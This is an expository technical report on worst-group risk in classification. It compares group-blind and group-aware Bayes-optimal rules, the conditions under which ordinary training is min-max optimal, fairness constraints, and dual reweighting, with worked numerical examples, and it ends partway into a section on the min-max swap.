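# Group-blind and group-aware classifiers: minimising the worst group's risk and reweighting imbalanced data

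## Risk, groups and imbalance: the terms needed

A classifier is a rule that takes a description of a case and returns one of a fixed set of labels. A bank's classifier might take an applicant's income and debts and return "will repay" or "will default"; a hospital's might take a chest X-ray and return "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". Engineers rarely write such rules by hand. They collect past cases with known labels and have a computer search for the rule that does best on them, almost always on average. A rule can do well on average and still do badly on a small group. For example, if a small hospital supplies a tenth of the cases and a large one supplies the rest, a classifier that errs on 5% of all patients may err on 2% of those at the large hospital and 32% of those at the small one.

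Several research communities work on this gap, including those that study fairness between demographic groups, rare classes such as rare diseases, and neural networks that rely on misleading shortcuts. They often use the same word to mean different things, so the terms need defining first.

### Loss and risk

A loss function assigns a number to each prediction. The Carnegie Mellon University lecture notes *Predictions and Decision Theory* define the loss as "how much it hurts" to take a certain action when the world turns out a certain way. For a classifier, the action is the predicted label and the state of the world is the true label. The simplest loss is the zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. Neural networks are usually trained with the smoother cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the correct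 label. The loss is about 0.7 if that probability was 50% and about 4.6 if it was 1%, so confident mistakes have the largest losses.

The risk of a classifier f is its expected loss on a case (x, y) drawn at random from the population, with x the inputs and y the true label:

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)]

Under the zero-one loss, the risk is the error rate. The whole population is never available, so training uses the average loss over n collected examples. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) means choosing, from a family of classifiers, the one with the smallest average loss on these examples. The family might be all decision trees up to a certain depth, or all settings of a neural network's parameters. ERM is what most people mean by ordinary training, and it weights every example equally.

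### Group risk and the average

Now divide the population into groups. The group risk R_g(f) is the expected loss of f on cases from group g alone. To estimate it from data, one averages the loss over the n_g examples that belong to the group, as *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) does in the same notation. The link between group risks and the overall risk is a weighted sum, which Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, state as

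R(f) = Σ_g π_g R_g(f)

where π_g is the share of the population in group g. The formula is only bookkeeping. Add up the losses group by group, and group g contributes n_g times its own average; divide the total by n, and that average carries the weight n_g/n. The groups must cover everybody and must not overlap. Sex and race do overlap, since each person has both, and Singh, Kleindessner and colleagues (2023), in *When do Minimax-fair Learning and Empirical Risk Minimization Coincide?*, deal with this by crossing them, so that the groups become Asian men, Black women and so on.

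Suppose one group makes up 90% of the data and another 10%. Classifier A errs on 6% of the large group and 11% of the small one. Classifier B errs on 5% of the large group and 20% of the small one. Both have an average error of 6.5% (0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 11 for A and 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 20 for B), so ERM ranks them equal. B's error is 9 points higher on the small group, but its 1-point advantage on the large group offsets this. If B's error on the large group were slightly lower, ERM would pick B.

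The exchange rate is the ratio of the two groups' shares, and in real datasets it can be far higher than nine to one. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists the sizes of the largest and smallest groups in the training sets of common benchmarks. Dividing the largest by the smallest gives the number of points the smallest group's error could rise for each point the largest group's error falls, without changing the average.

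| Dataset | Training examples | Largest group | Smallest group | Points lost per point gained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds (bird photographs) | 4,795 | 3,498 | 56 | 62 |
| CelebA (celebrity faces) | 162,770 | 71,629 | 1,387 | 52 |
| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | 206,175 | 67,376 | 1,521 | 44 |
| MIMICNotes (clinical notes) | 16,149 | 8,359 | 676 | 12 |
| CXRMultisite (chest X-rays) | 338,134 | 299,089 | 574 | 521 |

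The last row means that a classifier could go from always right to always wrong on the smallest group of X-rays, and a 0.2-point drop in error on the largest group would keep the average error rate the same. The 521-point rise is not literally possible, since an error rate can rise by at most 100 points.

In ERM, a group's share of the training data determines both how much its errors count and how much information the data hold about it. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) separates the two, so that a planner can collect more data on a group or give its errors more weight without doing the other. The groups with the least influence on the average are also the ones whose risk is hardest to measure. As Choi and Seo (2025) point out in *Deep Minimax Classifiers for Imbalanced Datasets*, the expected squared error of an estimated error rate is inversely proportional to the number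 of examples. If the true rate is 20%, an estimate from 56 independent examples has a standard error of about 5 points, against 0.7 points for an estimate from 3,498.

### Three uses of the group label

Somebody has to record which group each case belongs to, and that record can serve in training, at prediction and in evaluation.

In training, the algorithm uses the group label to split the loss. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, train on triplets of input, label and group so that they can compute each group's loss separately, but they assume that the group of a new case is unknown. Some methods train without group labels but choose between versions of the model using a small validation set that has them. One is Just Train Twice, which trains a second model with extra copies of the examples that the first one got wrong.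 Gourabathina and colleagues object that such methods are counted as needing no group information when they do need some.

A classifier may receive the group label as an input at prediction, alongside ordinary inputs such as income or the pixels of a photograph. Hou and Zhang (2024), in *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification*, call a classifier group-aware if it uses both the ordinary inputs and the group, and group-blind if it uses only the ordinary inputs. This report uses the terms in the same way, so a model trained with a group label for every example is still group-blind if it does not receive the label when it classifies a new case.

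Terminology varies between papers. *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* (2026) uses "attribute-aware" and "attribute-blind" for what this report calls group-aware and group-blind. Gourabathina and colleagues use "group-aware" for methods that need group labels in training, and those methods mostly produce classifiers that are group-blind in the sense used here.

Classifiers are often group-blind for legal reasons. Hou and Zhang cite the US Supreme Court's ban on the use of race in college admissions. Sometimes the group label is missing for new cases, and a developer may consider predicting it from the other inputs. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) warns against treating a predicted group as equivalent to one a person has disclosed, because prediction assigns a sensitive label to people who never gave one, and some of those labels are wrong.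 Recorded labels also need care. The "Male" field in CelebA is a third party's annotation of a photograph and may not match the person's own account.

The inputs to a group-blind classifier can still contain information about the group. Singh and colleagues give the example of a table with columns for age, job and income, where the groups are "young" and "old". Deleting the group column makes the classifier group-blind by definition, but the age column still determines the group.

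Disaggregated evaluation uses group labels to compute error rates for each group. A group-blind classifier can also be evaluated this way if the test cases have group labels. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, argue that a gap between groups does not by itself show that a model is bad, because the cases in one group may be harder to predict than those in another. When they are, even a model that does as well as possible on every group will usually have unequal error rates.

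### Groups by trait, and groups by label and attribute

The word "group" has two rather different meanings. In the fairness literature, a group is usually a trait of the person or the case, such as sex, race or the hospital that took the X-ray. Singh and colleagues use 36 combinations of tabular dataset and grouping, with groups defined by sex, race, age band, country or occupation. Membership may help predict the label but does not determine it; some women repay loans and some do not, for example. A group-aware classifier makes sense in this setting, though it may not be better than a group-blind one, or legal.

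In much of the neural-network literature, a group is a combination of one label value and one attribute value. Sagawa and colleagues built the Waterbirds dataset by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The two bird types and two backgrounds, water and land, give four groups. Most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land, and the smallest group is the 56 waterbirds on land. A classifier that used only the background would get all 56 wrong, which would add 1.2 percentage points to its average training error.

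The other two datasets have the same structure. In CelebA the label is hair colour and the attribute is sex, and the smallest group is blond men. In MultiNLI the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the attribute is whether a negation word such as "never" appears. Annotators tended to use negation when they wrote contradictions, so the rare group consists of sentences that contain a negation but still follow from the other sentence.

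A group-aware classifier makes no sense for groups of this kind. The group "waterbird on land" includes the class to be predicted, and nobody could supply it for a new photograph without first identifying the bird. The attribute alone, land or water, would be a legitimate input. The group determines the class, but not the reverse. In the benchmarks used in *BARACK* (2022), a method for training when only some examples have group labels, every class is a union of separate groups, and on two of the datasets knowing the class only cuts the candidate groups from ten to five.

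Whether groups are defined by a trait alone or by a trait and the label together affects which failures are visible. Suppose a CelebA classifier labels every man dark-haired. Few of the men are blond, so its error on men as a whole is low, but its error on blond men is 100%. Comparing only men with women would miss this. Two methods that both aim to protect the worst-off group may therefore protect different people. For example, *OxonFair* (2024) compares its fairness toolkit, which groups people by traits such as ethnicity or gender, with earlier methods that group them by both trait and label.

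### Class imbalance

When the label alone defines the groups, the groups are the classes, and the problem is class imbalance if one label is much rarer than another. The formula for the average is still the same. Choi and Seo write the total error as the sum of the classes' error rates, each multiplied by the class's share of the data. Classifiers for imbalanced classes are always group-blind because the class is what they have to predict. Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020) can apply the fairness method in *Minimax Pareto Fairness* to rare classes unchanged because it does not need the group at prediction.

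*Beyond Synthetic Augmentation* (2025) gives the standard example of a classifier that always predicts "negative" on data that is 95% negative and 5% positive. It is 95% accurate but finds no positive cases. Its balanced accuracy, the mean of its accuracies on the two classes, is 50%, the same as a coin toss would get. Balanced accuracy gives each class equal weight regardless of size, and inverse-frequency weighting does the same in the training loss.

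### The Bayes-optimal classifier and the worst-group risk

The Bayes-optimal classifier is the one with the lowest possible risk given the inputs it receives. Under the zero-one loss, it returns the more probable label for each input. If 30% of the cases that share some input x are positive, it answers "negative" there and is wrong 30% of the time, which is the lowest error rate any rule with the same inputs can achieve at x. A group-blind Bayes-optimal classifier uses P(y = 1 | x), the probability of a positive label given the ordinary inputs, and a group-aware one uses P(y = 1 | x, g), which also takes the group into account. The Bayes-optimal classifier also depends on which average it minimises. *A Theoretical and Empirical Taxonomy of Imbalance in Binary Classification* (2026) describes a regime in which the Bayes-optimal classifier for ordinary average error assigns every case to the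 majority class. Suppose that one person in a thousand has a disease and that the test result that most strongly indicates it is a hundred times as common among the ill as among the healthy. A person with that result still has only a 9% chance of being ill, so predicting "healthy" for everyone minimises the error rate.

The worst-group risk of a classifier is the largest of its group risks, max_g R_g(f). For the hospital classifier at the start it is 32%, while the average risk is 5%. Papers on neural networks usually report worst-group accuracy instead, which is the test accuracy on the group where the model does worst. Sagawa and colleagues treat the worst-group risk as a guarantee, because if the mix of groups changes after training, the new average is still a weighted mean of the same group risks and cannot exceed the largest of them. The min-max problem is to choose the classifier that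 makes this largest risk as small as possible. Choi and Seo note that the worst group need not be the smallest. Of two equally rare classes, one may be easy to separate while the other overlaps with its neighbours and has a far higher error rate. The maximum covers only the groups that someone has defined. Gourabathina and colleagues observe that during the COVID-19 pandemic the clinically relevant groups of patients kept changing with new variants, vaccination and treatment practice, so a model built to protect the groups of the first months could fail on later ones.

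## The best classifier with and without the group label

The lowest risk a classifier can reach depends on its inputs. To isolate what the group label contributes, we first assume that we know every probability exactly, as if we had unlimited training data, and that we can use any function of the inputs as a classifier. Neither assumption holds in real training, and we drop both at the end of the section.

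### The two Bayes-optimal rules

Start with a group-aware classifier. Write η_g(x) for P(y = 1 | x, g), the share of positive cases among members of group g with inputs x. Let f(x, g) be the probability that the classifier predicts "positive" for such a case. An ordinary classifier has f equal to 0 or 1, and a randomised classifier can have any value in between. The classifier is wrong when it predicts "positive" for a negative case or "negative" for a positive one, so its error rate on these cases is

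f(x, g)(1 − η_g(x)) + (1 − f(x, g)) η_g(x) = η_g(x) + f(x, g)(1 − 2η_g(x))

The engineer controls only f. If η_g(x) is above 1/2, the last bracket is negative and f = 1 gives the lowest error. If η_g(x) is below 1/2, f = 0 gives the lowest error, and at exactly 1/2 every choice is equally good. The overall risk is the average of this expression over all combinations of x and g, and f can be chosen separately for each combination, so the best choice at each one also minimises the average. The group-aware Bayes-optimal classifier therefore predicts "positive" wherever η_g(x) > 1/2. This classical result is the starting point for the theory in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban, 2024). If the risk weights false alarms by c and missed positives by 1 − c, the same calculation moves the threshold from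 1/2 to c.

A group-blind classifier has to give one answer, f(x), to everybody with inputs x, whichever group they belong to. The error rate has the same form as before, with η_g(x) replaced by its average over the groups present at x:

η(x) = Σ_g P(g | x) η_g(x)

The group-blind Bayes-optimal classifier predicts "positive" wherever η(x) > 1/2. The weight P(g | x) is group g's share of the cases with inputs x. By Bayes' theorem, it is proportional to π_g P(x | g), the group's share of the population times the frequency of x within the group.

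Subtracting 1/2 from both sides and doubling gives the equivalent condition Σ_g P(g | x)(2η_g(x) − 1) > 0. If two groups have different best predictions at x, one term in this sum is positive and the other negative, and the term with the larger absolute value determines the prediction for both groups. This is usually the larger group's term, but it can be the smaller group's if that group's labels are much easier to predict at x, or if x is rare in the larger group.

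*Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* treats the group-aware setting as a special case of the group-blind one in which P(g | x) is always 0 or 1. If x already includes the group, the average over groups has only one nonzero term, so the two rules are the same.

### An example with three input values

Suppose that 90% of the data come from group A and 10% from group B, and that x is low, middle or high. In both groups, the best prediction is "negative" when x is low and "positive" when x is high, and each is wrong 10% of the time. The groups differ when x is middle, as it is for 40% of A and 50% of B. In that case, P(y = 1) is 0.2 in A and 0.9 in B.

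The group-aware classifier predicts "negative" for A's middle cases, with 20% errors, and "positive" for B's, with 10% errors. The group risks are

R_A = 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.14

R_B = 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.10

The group-blind classifier's prediction for the middle cases depends on the mix of groups among them. Middle cases from A make up 36% of all the data (0.9 × 0.4), and those from B make up 5% (0.1 × 0.5). Averaging over both groups gives η(middle) = (36 × 0.2 + 5 × 0.9) / 41 ≈ 0.29, so the classifier predicts "negative" for all of them. A's risk stays at 0.14, while B's rises to 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.50.

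| Bayes-optimal classifier | Risk in A | Risk in B | Average risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group-aware | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.136 |
| Group-blind | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.176 |

Without the label, the average risk is 4 points higher and B's risk is 40 points higher. More data would not help, because the calculation already uses the true probabilities. A group-blind classifier could lower B's risk to 0.10 by predicting "positive" at middle, but it would then be wrong on 80% of A's middle cases, which would raise A's risk to 0.38. Randomising at middle gives risks in between, so a group-blind classifier can lower B's risk only by raising A's. ERM would predict "positive" at middle if B made up more than 37.5% of the data. This threshold is below half because B's labels at middle are easier to predict than A's.

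There is no such trade-off for the group-aware classifier, because it has separate rules for A and B, and changing one doesn't affect the other group's risk. It therefore minimises every group's risk at once. For any group weights λ, the weighted risk Σ_g λ_g R_g(f) is lowest when each R_g(f) is lowest, so weights of 0.9 and 0.1 lead to the same classifier as weights of 0.5 and 0.5. If a group's weight is zero, its predictions don't affect the weighted risk, so other classifiers may do equally well, but this one is still optimal. It also solves the min-max problem, since no classifier can bring A's risk below 0.14. The worst-off group is now A, the large group, whose middle cases are hard to predict. Raising B's risk to 0.14 would make the risks equal without helping anyone in A.

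### How much a group loses

The blind rule does worse than the aware rule for a group only on cases where the two disagree. On each such case, the blind rule's error rate is higher by |2η_g(x) − 1|. For B, the rules disagree on half the cases and the difference is 0.8, which gives the 0.40 in the table. This excess is B's regret, its risk minus the lowest risk that any allowed classifier could reach on B.

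Two quantities drive the loss: how much the groups' labels differ at the same x, and how much the groups' inputs overlap. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *To Split or Not to Split*, prove upper and lower bounds built from them. They define the "benefit-of-splitting" as

min over f of max_g L_g(f) − max_g of min over f of L_g(f)

Here L_g is a performance measure for group g, where lower is better. The first term is the worst group's L_g under the best single group-blind classifier, and the second is the worst group's L_g when each group has its own best classifier. The difference is never negative. One of the paper's measures is the average distance between the predicted probability and η_g(x), which excludes errors that no classifier could avoid.

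The bounds imply that splitting helps little when the two groups have similar label probabilities, or when their inputs overlap so little that a classifier can mostly infer the group from x. Splitting helps most when the groups have similar inputs but different label probabilities, as at middle in the example. Under the conditions of the lower bound, no group-blind classifier can predict well for both groups, whatever the sample size or type of model.

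A single classifier does not always have a higher worst-group risk than group-specific classifiers when the groups' best rules differ. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) states a theorem that it does, for subgroups within a class, such as waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land. The proof shows only that the gap is at least zero in general, and that it is strictly positive in a particular model with normally distributed features. In that model the gap is Φ(−μ_c) − Φ(−√(μ_s² + μ_c²)), where Φ is the normal distribution function, μ_c is the strength of the real signal and μ_s is the strength of the misleading one. With μ_c = 1 and μ_s = 2, the gap is 14.6 percentage points.

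The general statement is too strong. If only 2% of B is at middle in the example, the best predictions there still differ between the groups, but B's risk under A's rule is only 0.116. Without the label, B's risk is 1.6 percentage points higher, but the worst-group risk is still A's 0.14.

The 14.6-point gain is also hard to achieve in practice, because separate classifiers help only if each case goes to the right one. For a bird photograph, that requires knowing whether the background matches the bird. Garg and colleagues train a neural network with separate output heads for "easy" and "hard" cases and let the highest-scoring head determine the prediction. They note that the benefit depends on how accurately this method routes cases.

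### When ordinary training is already min-max optimal

If the group column is part of x, a flexible model trained by ERM can learn the group-aware rule by itself. The theorem of Singh and colleagues makes this precise. It has two conditions on the family F of classifiers and the training data:

- **Recoverable groups.** For each group g, F contains a function A_g(x) that equals 1 on the group's training cases and 0 on all others.
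- **Rich model class.** If f, f′ and h are in F, so is the combination h(x) f(x) + (1 − h(x)) f′(x).

Under these conditions, every ERM solution has the lowest risk that F allows on each group separately, and so it also minimises the worst-group risk. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose an ERM solution f† did worse on some group g than another classifier f_g in F. Build the classifier

e(x) = A_g(x) f_g(x) + (1 − A_g(x)) f†(x)

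The classifier that agrees with f_g on group g and with f† everywhere else is in F, by the second condition. Its total loss is lower than that of f†, because its loss is lower on group g and the same elsewhere. But f† has the lowest total loss in F, so no such f_g can exist.

The first condition holds automatically if the data include a group column. The second requires a model that can follow one rule for some cases and another for the rest. A decision tree can do this by splitting on the group first. Singh and colleagues also list random forests and boosted trees of unlimited depth, and neural networks as universal approximators. Linear classifiers do not qualify, because switching between two linear rules does not in general give a linear rule. Singh and colleagues concede that the condition is difficult to check for a particular model and dataset.

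The theorem concerns risk on the training set, which matters a great deal for flexible models. Suppose the three-value data had no group column but gave every case a unique serial number. A large enough model could memorise which serial numbers belong to B. Both conditions would hold and ERM would be min-max optimal on the training data, but the model would have learned nothing about new cases from B. The theorem applies to new cases only if x also reveals the group there and the model learns the connection from the available data. The theory leaves out errors due to small samples, and a separate experiment tests the result on held-out tabular data.

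They also prove a version for partly recoverable groups. If some function in F picks out a fraction k of group g and no one from any other group, ERM matches the best group-specific classifier on that fraction. For example, if the occupation "retired" identified 60% of the old people in a dataset and no young ones, ERM would be optimal for those 60%. The result guarantees nothing for the other 40%, whose recorded features resemble those of younger people.

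ERM can be min-max optimal even when x says nothing about the group. It is enough that the label is independent of the group given x, so that η_g(x) is the same in every group, and that ERM finds the Bayes-optimal predictor for the dataset. A group's risk is

R_g(f) = Σ_x P(x | g) E[ℓ(f(x), y) | x]

The group affects only P(x | g), how often each x occurs, so the best prediction at each x is the same for every group and reweighting the groups does not change it. Zero-one loss requires only the weaker condition that η_g(x) is on the same side of 1/2 in every group. If P(y = 1) at middle were 0.2 in A and 0.4 in B, "negative" would be the best prediction for both groups, and a group-blind classifier would lose no accuracy there. Its cross-entropy would still be higher than a group-aware classifier's, because a single predicted probability cannot match both 0.2 and 0.4.

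The three-value example meets neither of these requirements, because middle cases come from both groups and their labels differ. Groups defined partly by the label usually don't meet them either, and Singh and colleagues point out that earlier experiments found differences between ERM and min-max training on groups of this kind. But a clear photograph of a waterbird on land shows both the bird and the background, so in principle x reveals the group and one classifier could be right on all four groups. If ERM still fails there, the cause is limited data or the training procedure, not the missing group label.

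### What blindness costs under a fairness constraint

Many developers want error rates or approval rates to be similar across groups, because of law or policy. This aim differs from minimising the worst group's risk. Demographic parity requires the same share of positive predictions in each group. Equality of opportunity requires the same true positive rate, which is the share of truly positive cases that the classifier labels "positive". In practice, the constraint allows a gap between groups of up to some tolerance α. Zeng and colleagues prove that, for common measures of this gap, the lowest achievable error is a convex function of the allowed gap, so each further reduction of the same size raises that error by at least as much as the one before.

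Hou and Zhang derive the most accurate classifier that satisfies such a constraint, for two groups. With or without the group label, it predicts "positive" when

2η − 1 > λφ

Here η is η_g(x) for a group-aware classifier and η(x) for a group-blind one. With λ = 0 this is the ordinary Bayes rule. The term φ sets the direction and relative size of the adjustment for each case, and λ sets its overall strength. (This λ is a single multiplier on the constraint, not a set of group weights.)

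Under equality of opportunity, the best group-aware classifier uses one threshold per group. Suppose that 40% of the population are positive cases in group 1, 10% are positive cases in group 2, and group 1 has the higher true positive rate. With λ = 0.05, group 1's threshold rises from 0.50 to 1/(2 − 0.05/0.4) ≈ 0.53, and group 2's falls to 1/(2 + 0.05/0.1) = 0.40. Group 2's threshold moves further because the formula divides λ by the proportion of the population who are positive cases in that group.

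A group-blind classifier has to use an estimate of the group instead. Let ρ_1 and ρ_2 be the probabilities that a positive case with inputs x belongs to group 1 or group 2. The threshold on η(x) becomes

1 / (2 − λ(ρ_1/0.4 − ρ_2/0.1))

If x makes it certain that the case is from group 2, the threshold is 0.40, as before. If the two groups are equally likely, it is 0.46. If ρ_2 equals group 2's share of all positive cases, 0.2, x carries no information about the group and the threshold stays at 0.50. Hou and Zhang interpret the sign of φ as the best guess of the group and the magnitude of φ as the confidence in that guess.

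An uncertain guess weakens the adjustment, so the same reduction in the gap needs a larger λ. In the group-aware setting λ never exceeds 1 for equality of opportunity, however strict the constraint. In the group-blind setting there are distributions for which it grows in proportion to 1/α. A large λ also magnifies any mistakes in the group estimate. Hou and Zhang prove a lower bound on the excess risk, which is the error above that of the best classifier satisfying the same constraint. For N training cases and d inputs, the group-blind bound includes a term of order

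(|λ| N^(−β/(2β + d)))^(1 + γ)

that the group-aware bound lacks. Here β measures how smoothly group membership varies with x, and γ is larger when fewer cases lie near the decision boundary. If γ is 1, doubling λ makes this term four times as large. When α is too small for the data, every method that reliably meets the constraint has an excess risk that does not shrink towards zero on some distributions. These are worst-case results. They show that no algorithm can avoid the cost everywhere, and a dataset whose inputs predict the group well may involve much less of it.

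*A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (Xian and Zhao, 2024) extends the same structure to more than two classes and to overlapping groups. Its classifier adds an offset to the risk of each label, equal to a weighted sum of the probabilities of belonging to each group. For demographic parity, these probabilities are known exactly when the classifier has the group label. For equality of opportunity, they must be estimated even then, because the groups are defined partly by the true label, which is unknown at prediction time.

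### When a constraint makes groups worse off

A constraint can narrow the gap between groups without making anyone better off. Yang, Chang and Chen (2026), in *Fairness May Backfire*, study who gains and who loses when the best constrained classifier replaces the best unconstrained one. A positive prediction is desirable, such as being offered a loan. The advantaged group is the one with the higher rate of positive predictions before the constraint is imposed (or the higher true or false positive rate, depending on the constraint).

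With the group label, the constraint always raises the threshold for the advantaged group and lowers it for the disadvantaged one, unless it already holds. The advantaged group's rate can only fall and the other's can only rise. Precision, the share of accepted people who are truly positive, moves in the opposite direction to the rate in each group. In lending, more disadvantaged applicants get loans, but a larger share of the group's borrowers default, which may harm those borrowers and make the group look riskier to lenders.

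If a classifier cannot use the group label, limiting the gap in acceptance rates can lower both groups' rates, raise both, or move them towards each other. Suppose a lender has two equally large groups of applicants, whose files are either strong or weak. Strong files make up 80% of the advantaged group and 40% of the disadvantaged group. The probability of repayment depends only on the file. The lender accepts files whose probability of repayment is above 1/2, which are the strong ones, so the gap in acceptance rates is 40 percentage points. A new rule limits the gap to 20 points.

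| Repayment probability (strong, weak) | Cheapest group-blind change | Advantaged group's rate | Disadvantaged group's rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6, 0.1 | Reject half of the strong files at random | 80% → 40% | 40% → 20% |
| 0.9, 0.45 | Accept half of the weak files at random | 80% → 90% | 40% → 70% |

In the first row, strong applicants are only slightly above the cut-off, so rejecting them reduces accuracy a little, while accepting weak ones would reduce it a lot. A rule meant to help the disadvantaged group rejects half of that group's strong applicants. Yang and colleagues call people whose inputs resemble those of the other group "masked" candidates. In the second row, weak applicants are only slightly below the cut-off, so accepting them reduces accuracy a little.

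A group-aware lender in the first row could reject a quarter of the advantaged group's strong files and keep its decisions for the disadvantaged group unchanged, giving rates of 60% and 40%. This adds 2 points to the average error. The group-blind change adds 6 points because it has to reject people from both groups to reduce the gap.

Yang and colleagues prove that both rates fall if, as the constraint tightens, the changes that meet it with the least loss of accuracy are always rejections of people who look advantaged. Both rates rise if those changes are always acceptances of people who look disadvantaged. The formal conditions are strict. The first implies that the unconstrained classifier accepts nobody who looks disadvantaged, and the second implies that it accepts everyone who looks advantaged. Real populations will often fall between the two, where the theorem does not determine whether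 the rates rise or fall. The theorem therefore shows that a group-blind constraint can harm the group it is meant to protect, but not how often it does. Singh and colleagues mention a related danger, that equalising errors may make the better-off group worse off without helping the others, and give it as a reason to minimise the worst group's error instead.

### When the group label does harm

A group-aware classifier is at least as good as a group-blind one for every group if the model can be any function and the data are unlimited. With a restricted model, adding the group label can reduce the average error and still make one group worse off.

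Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022), in *When Personalization Harms Performance*, give a small example with 101 people, where age and sex are the only information. All 25 young men and 25 old women are positive, and all 24 young women and 27 old men are negative. A model without these attributes has to give everyone the same answer. The best answer is "negative", which makes 50 errors, none on young women.

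A linear classifier that uses age and sex computes a score by adding a constant, a number for sex and a number for age, and predicts "positive" if the score is above zero. A perfect classifier would need positive scores for young men and old women and negative scores for the other two groups. But the scores of young men and old women have the same sum as those of young women and old men, because each pair contains one man, one woman, one young person and one old person. One sum would have to be positive and the other negative, so no linear classifier of this kind is perfect. The best one predicts "positive" for everyone except old men. It makes 24 errors instead of 50, all on young women.

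A model with a separate term for each combination of age and sex would make no errors. The harm comes from giving the group label to a model that isn't flexible enough to use it properly. The rich-class condition in Singh and colleagues' theorem rules out such models. Suriyakumar and colleagues show the same effect with ordinary inputs. If a linear model has a separate intercept for each of three groups but one shared slope, and one group needs a different slope, the separate intercepts can improve predictions for the other two groups while making them worse for that group.

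Training a separate model for each group removes that restriction but leaves less data for each model. In the three-value example, suppose that P(y = 1) at middle is 0.8 in A and 0.6 in B, so that "positive" is the best prediction for both. A sample of 100 cases would typically include 36 middle cases from A and 5 from B. A group-blind classifier that takes the majority label among all 41 will almost always predict "positive". A group-aware one uses only B's five cases to make its prediction for B, and the majority of those is "negative" 32% of the time. Each time that happens, B's risk is 10 points higher than it needs to be, so using the label raises B's risk by about 3 points on average.

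Wang and colleagues analyse this trade-off for classifiers restricted to a given family and trained on finite samples. Splitting the data still helps more when the groups' best classifiers disagree and their inputs are similar, but the result also depends on model complexity and the number of cases in each group. A developer can check for harm by training a second model without the group label and comparing the two models on held-out cases from each group. Suriyakumar and colleagues propose that every group should do at least as well with the group-aware model as with the one trained without the label, and at least as well as it would by reporting a different group. If either condition fails, some people would get more accurate predictions by withholding or misreporting their group.

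## Minimising the worst group's risk, and the dual problem with group weights

A group-blind classifier often has to exchange one group's risk for another's, and ERM makes that exchange according to group size. The min-max problem ignores size and considers only the group that does worst:

min over f of max over g of R_g(f)

### From a maximum over groups to a maximum over weights

The worst group can change whenever f changes, which makes the inner maximum awkward to handle. A maximum over group weights gives the same number and is easier to work with:

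max over g of R_g(f) = max over λ of Σ_g λ_g R_g(f)

A weighted average of several numbers cannot exceed the largest of them, and it equals the largest when all the weight is on that number. The worst group's risk is therefore the maximum, over all group weights λ, of the weighted average of the group risks, and Sagawa and colleagues write their training problem in this form. Each λ describes a possible test population in which group g has proportion λ_g.

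The problem is now a game between two players. A designer picks a classifier, and an opponent who has seen it picks the mix of groups on which it does worst. The dual problem reverses the order of play:

max over λ of min over f of Σ_g λ_g R_g(f)

In the dual problem, the opponent first chooses the group weights λ, and the designer then chooses the classifier with the lowest weighted risk. For any fixed λ, the designer's problem is ordinary training on reweighted data.

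The dual value cannot exceed the min-max value, because moving second is never a disadvantage. For any weights λ and any classifier f in the family, the smallest possible λ-weighted risk is at most the λ-weighted risk of f, which is at most f's largest group risk. Every choice of weights therefore gives a lower bound on the worst-group risk of every classifier in the family. If the smallest possible λ-weighted risk is 0.24 for some λ, no classifier in the family has a worst-group risk below 0.24.

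### Solving the three-value example

In the example, the groups' best predictions differ only when x is middle. Let t be the probability that a group-blind classifier predicts "positive" there. As t goes from 0 to 1, A's risk rises in a straight line from 0.14 to 0.38 and B's falls from 0.50 to 0.10:

R_A = 0.14 + 0.24t

R_B = 0.50 − 0.40t

Changing the predictions at low or high would raise both risks, so t is the only choice that matters. The larger of the two risks is smallest where the lines cross. Setting the risks equal gives t = 0.36/0.64 = 0.5625, where both are 0.275.

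For the dual, put weight λ_B on B and 1 − λ_B on A. The weighted risk is

0.14 + 0.36λ_B + (0.24 − 0.64λ_B)t

The designer picks t = 0 when the bracket is positive and t = 1 when it is negative. The bracket changes sign at λ_B = 0.375.

| Weight on B | Designer's best t | Smallest weighted risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 (B's share of the population) | 0 | 0.176 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.230 |
| 0.375 | any value | 0.275 |
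| 0.50 (inverse-frequency weights) | 1 | 0.240 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 0.170 |

The largest entry in the last column is 0.275, the same as the min-max value. The optimal weight on B is also the share of B at which ERM would switch its prediction for the middle cases. At any other weight, the designer can lower the weighted risk by choosing the better prediction for those cases.

Inverse-frequency weighting gives each group half the total weight, which is too much for B here. The classifier then predicts "positive" for every middle case, with risks of 0.38 in A and 0.10 in B, so A, the larger group, becomes the worst-off. The optimal weights count each example from B 5.4 times as much as one from A, while inverse-frequency weighting counts it nine times as much.

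If the classifier may not randomise, t has to be 0 or 1. The worst-group risk is 0.50 in one case and 0.38 in the other, so the lowest a deterministic classifier can achieve is 0.38. The dual value is still 0.275, because a designer who already knows the weights never needs to randomise. The duality gap of 0.105 is the extra worst-group risk that comes from having to move first with only two options.

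### What the swap needs

The gap arises because, without randomisation, the only useful pairs of risks (A's first, then B's) are (0.14, 0.50) and (0.38, 0.10). Randomising makes every point on the line between them available, including (0.275, 0.275).

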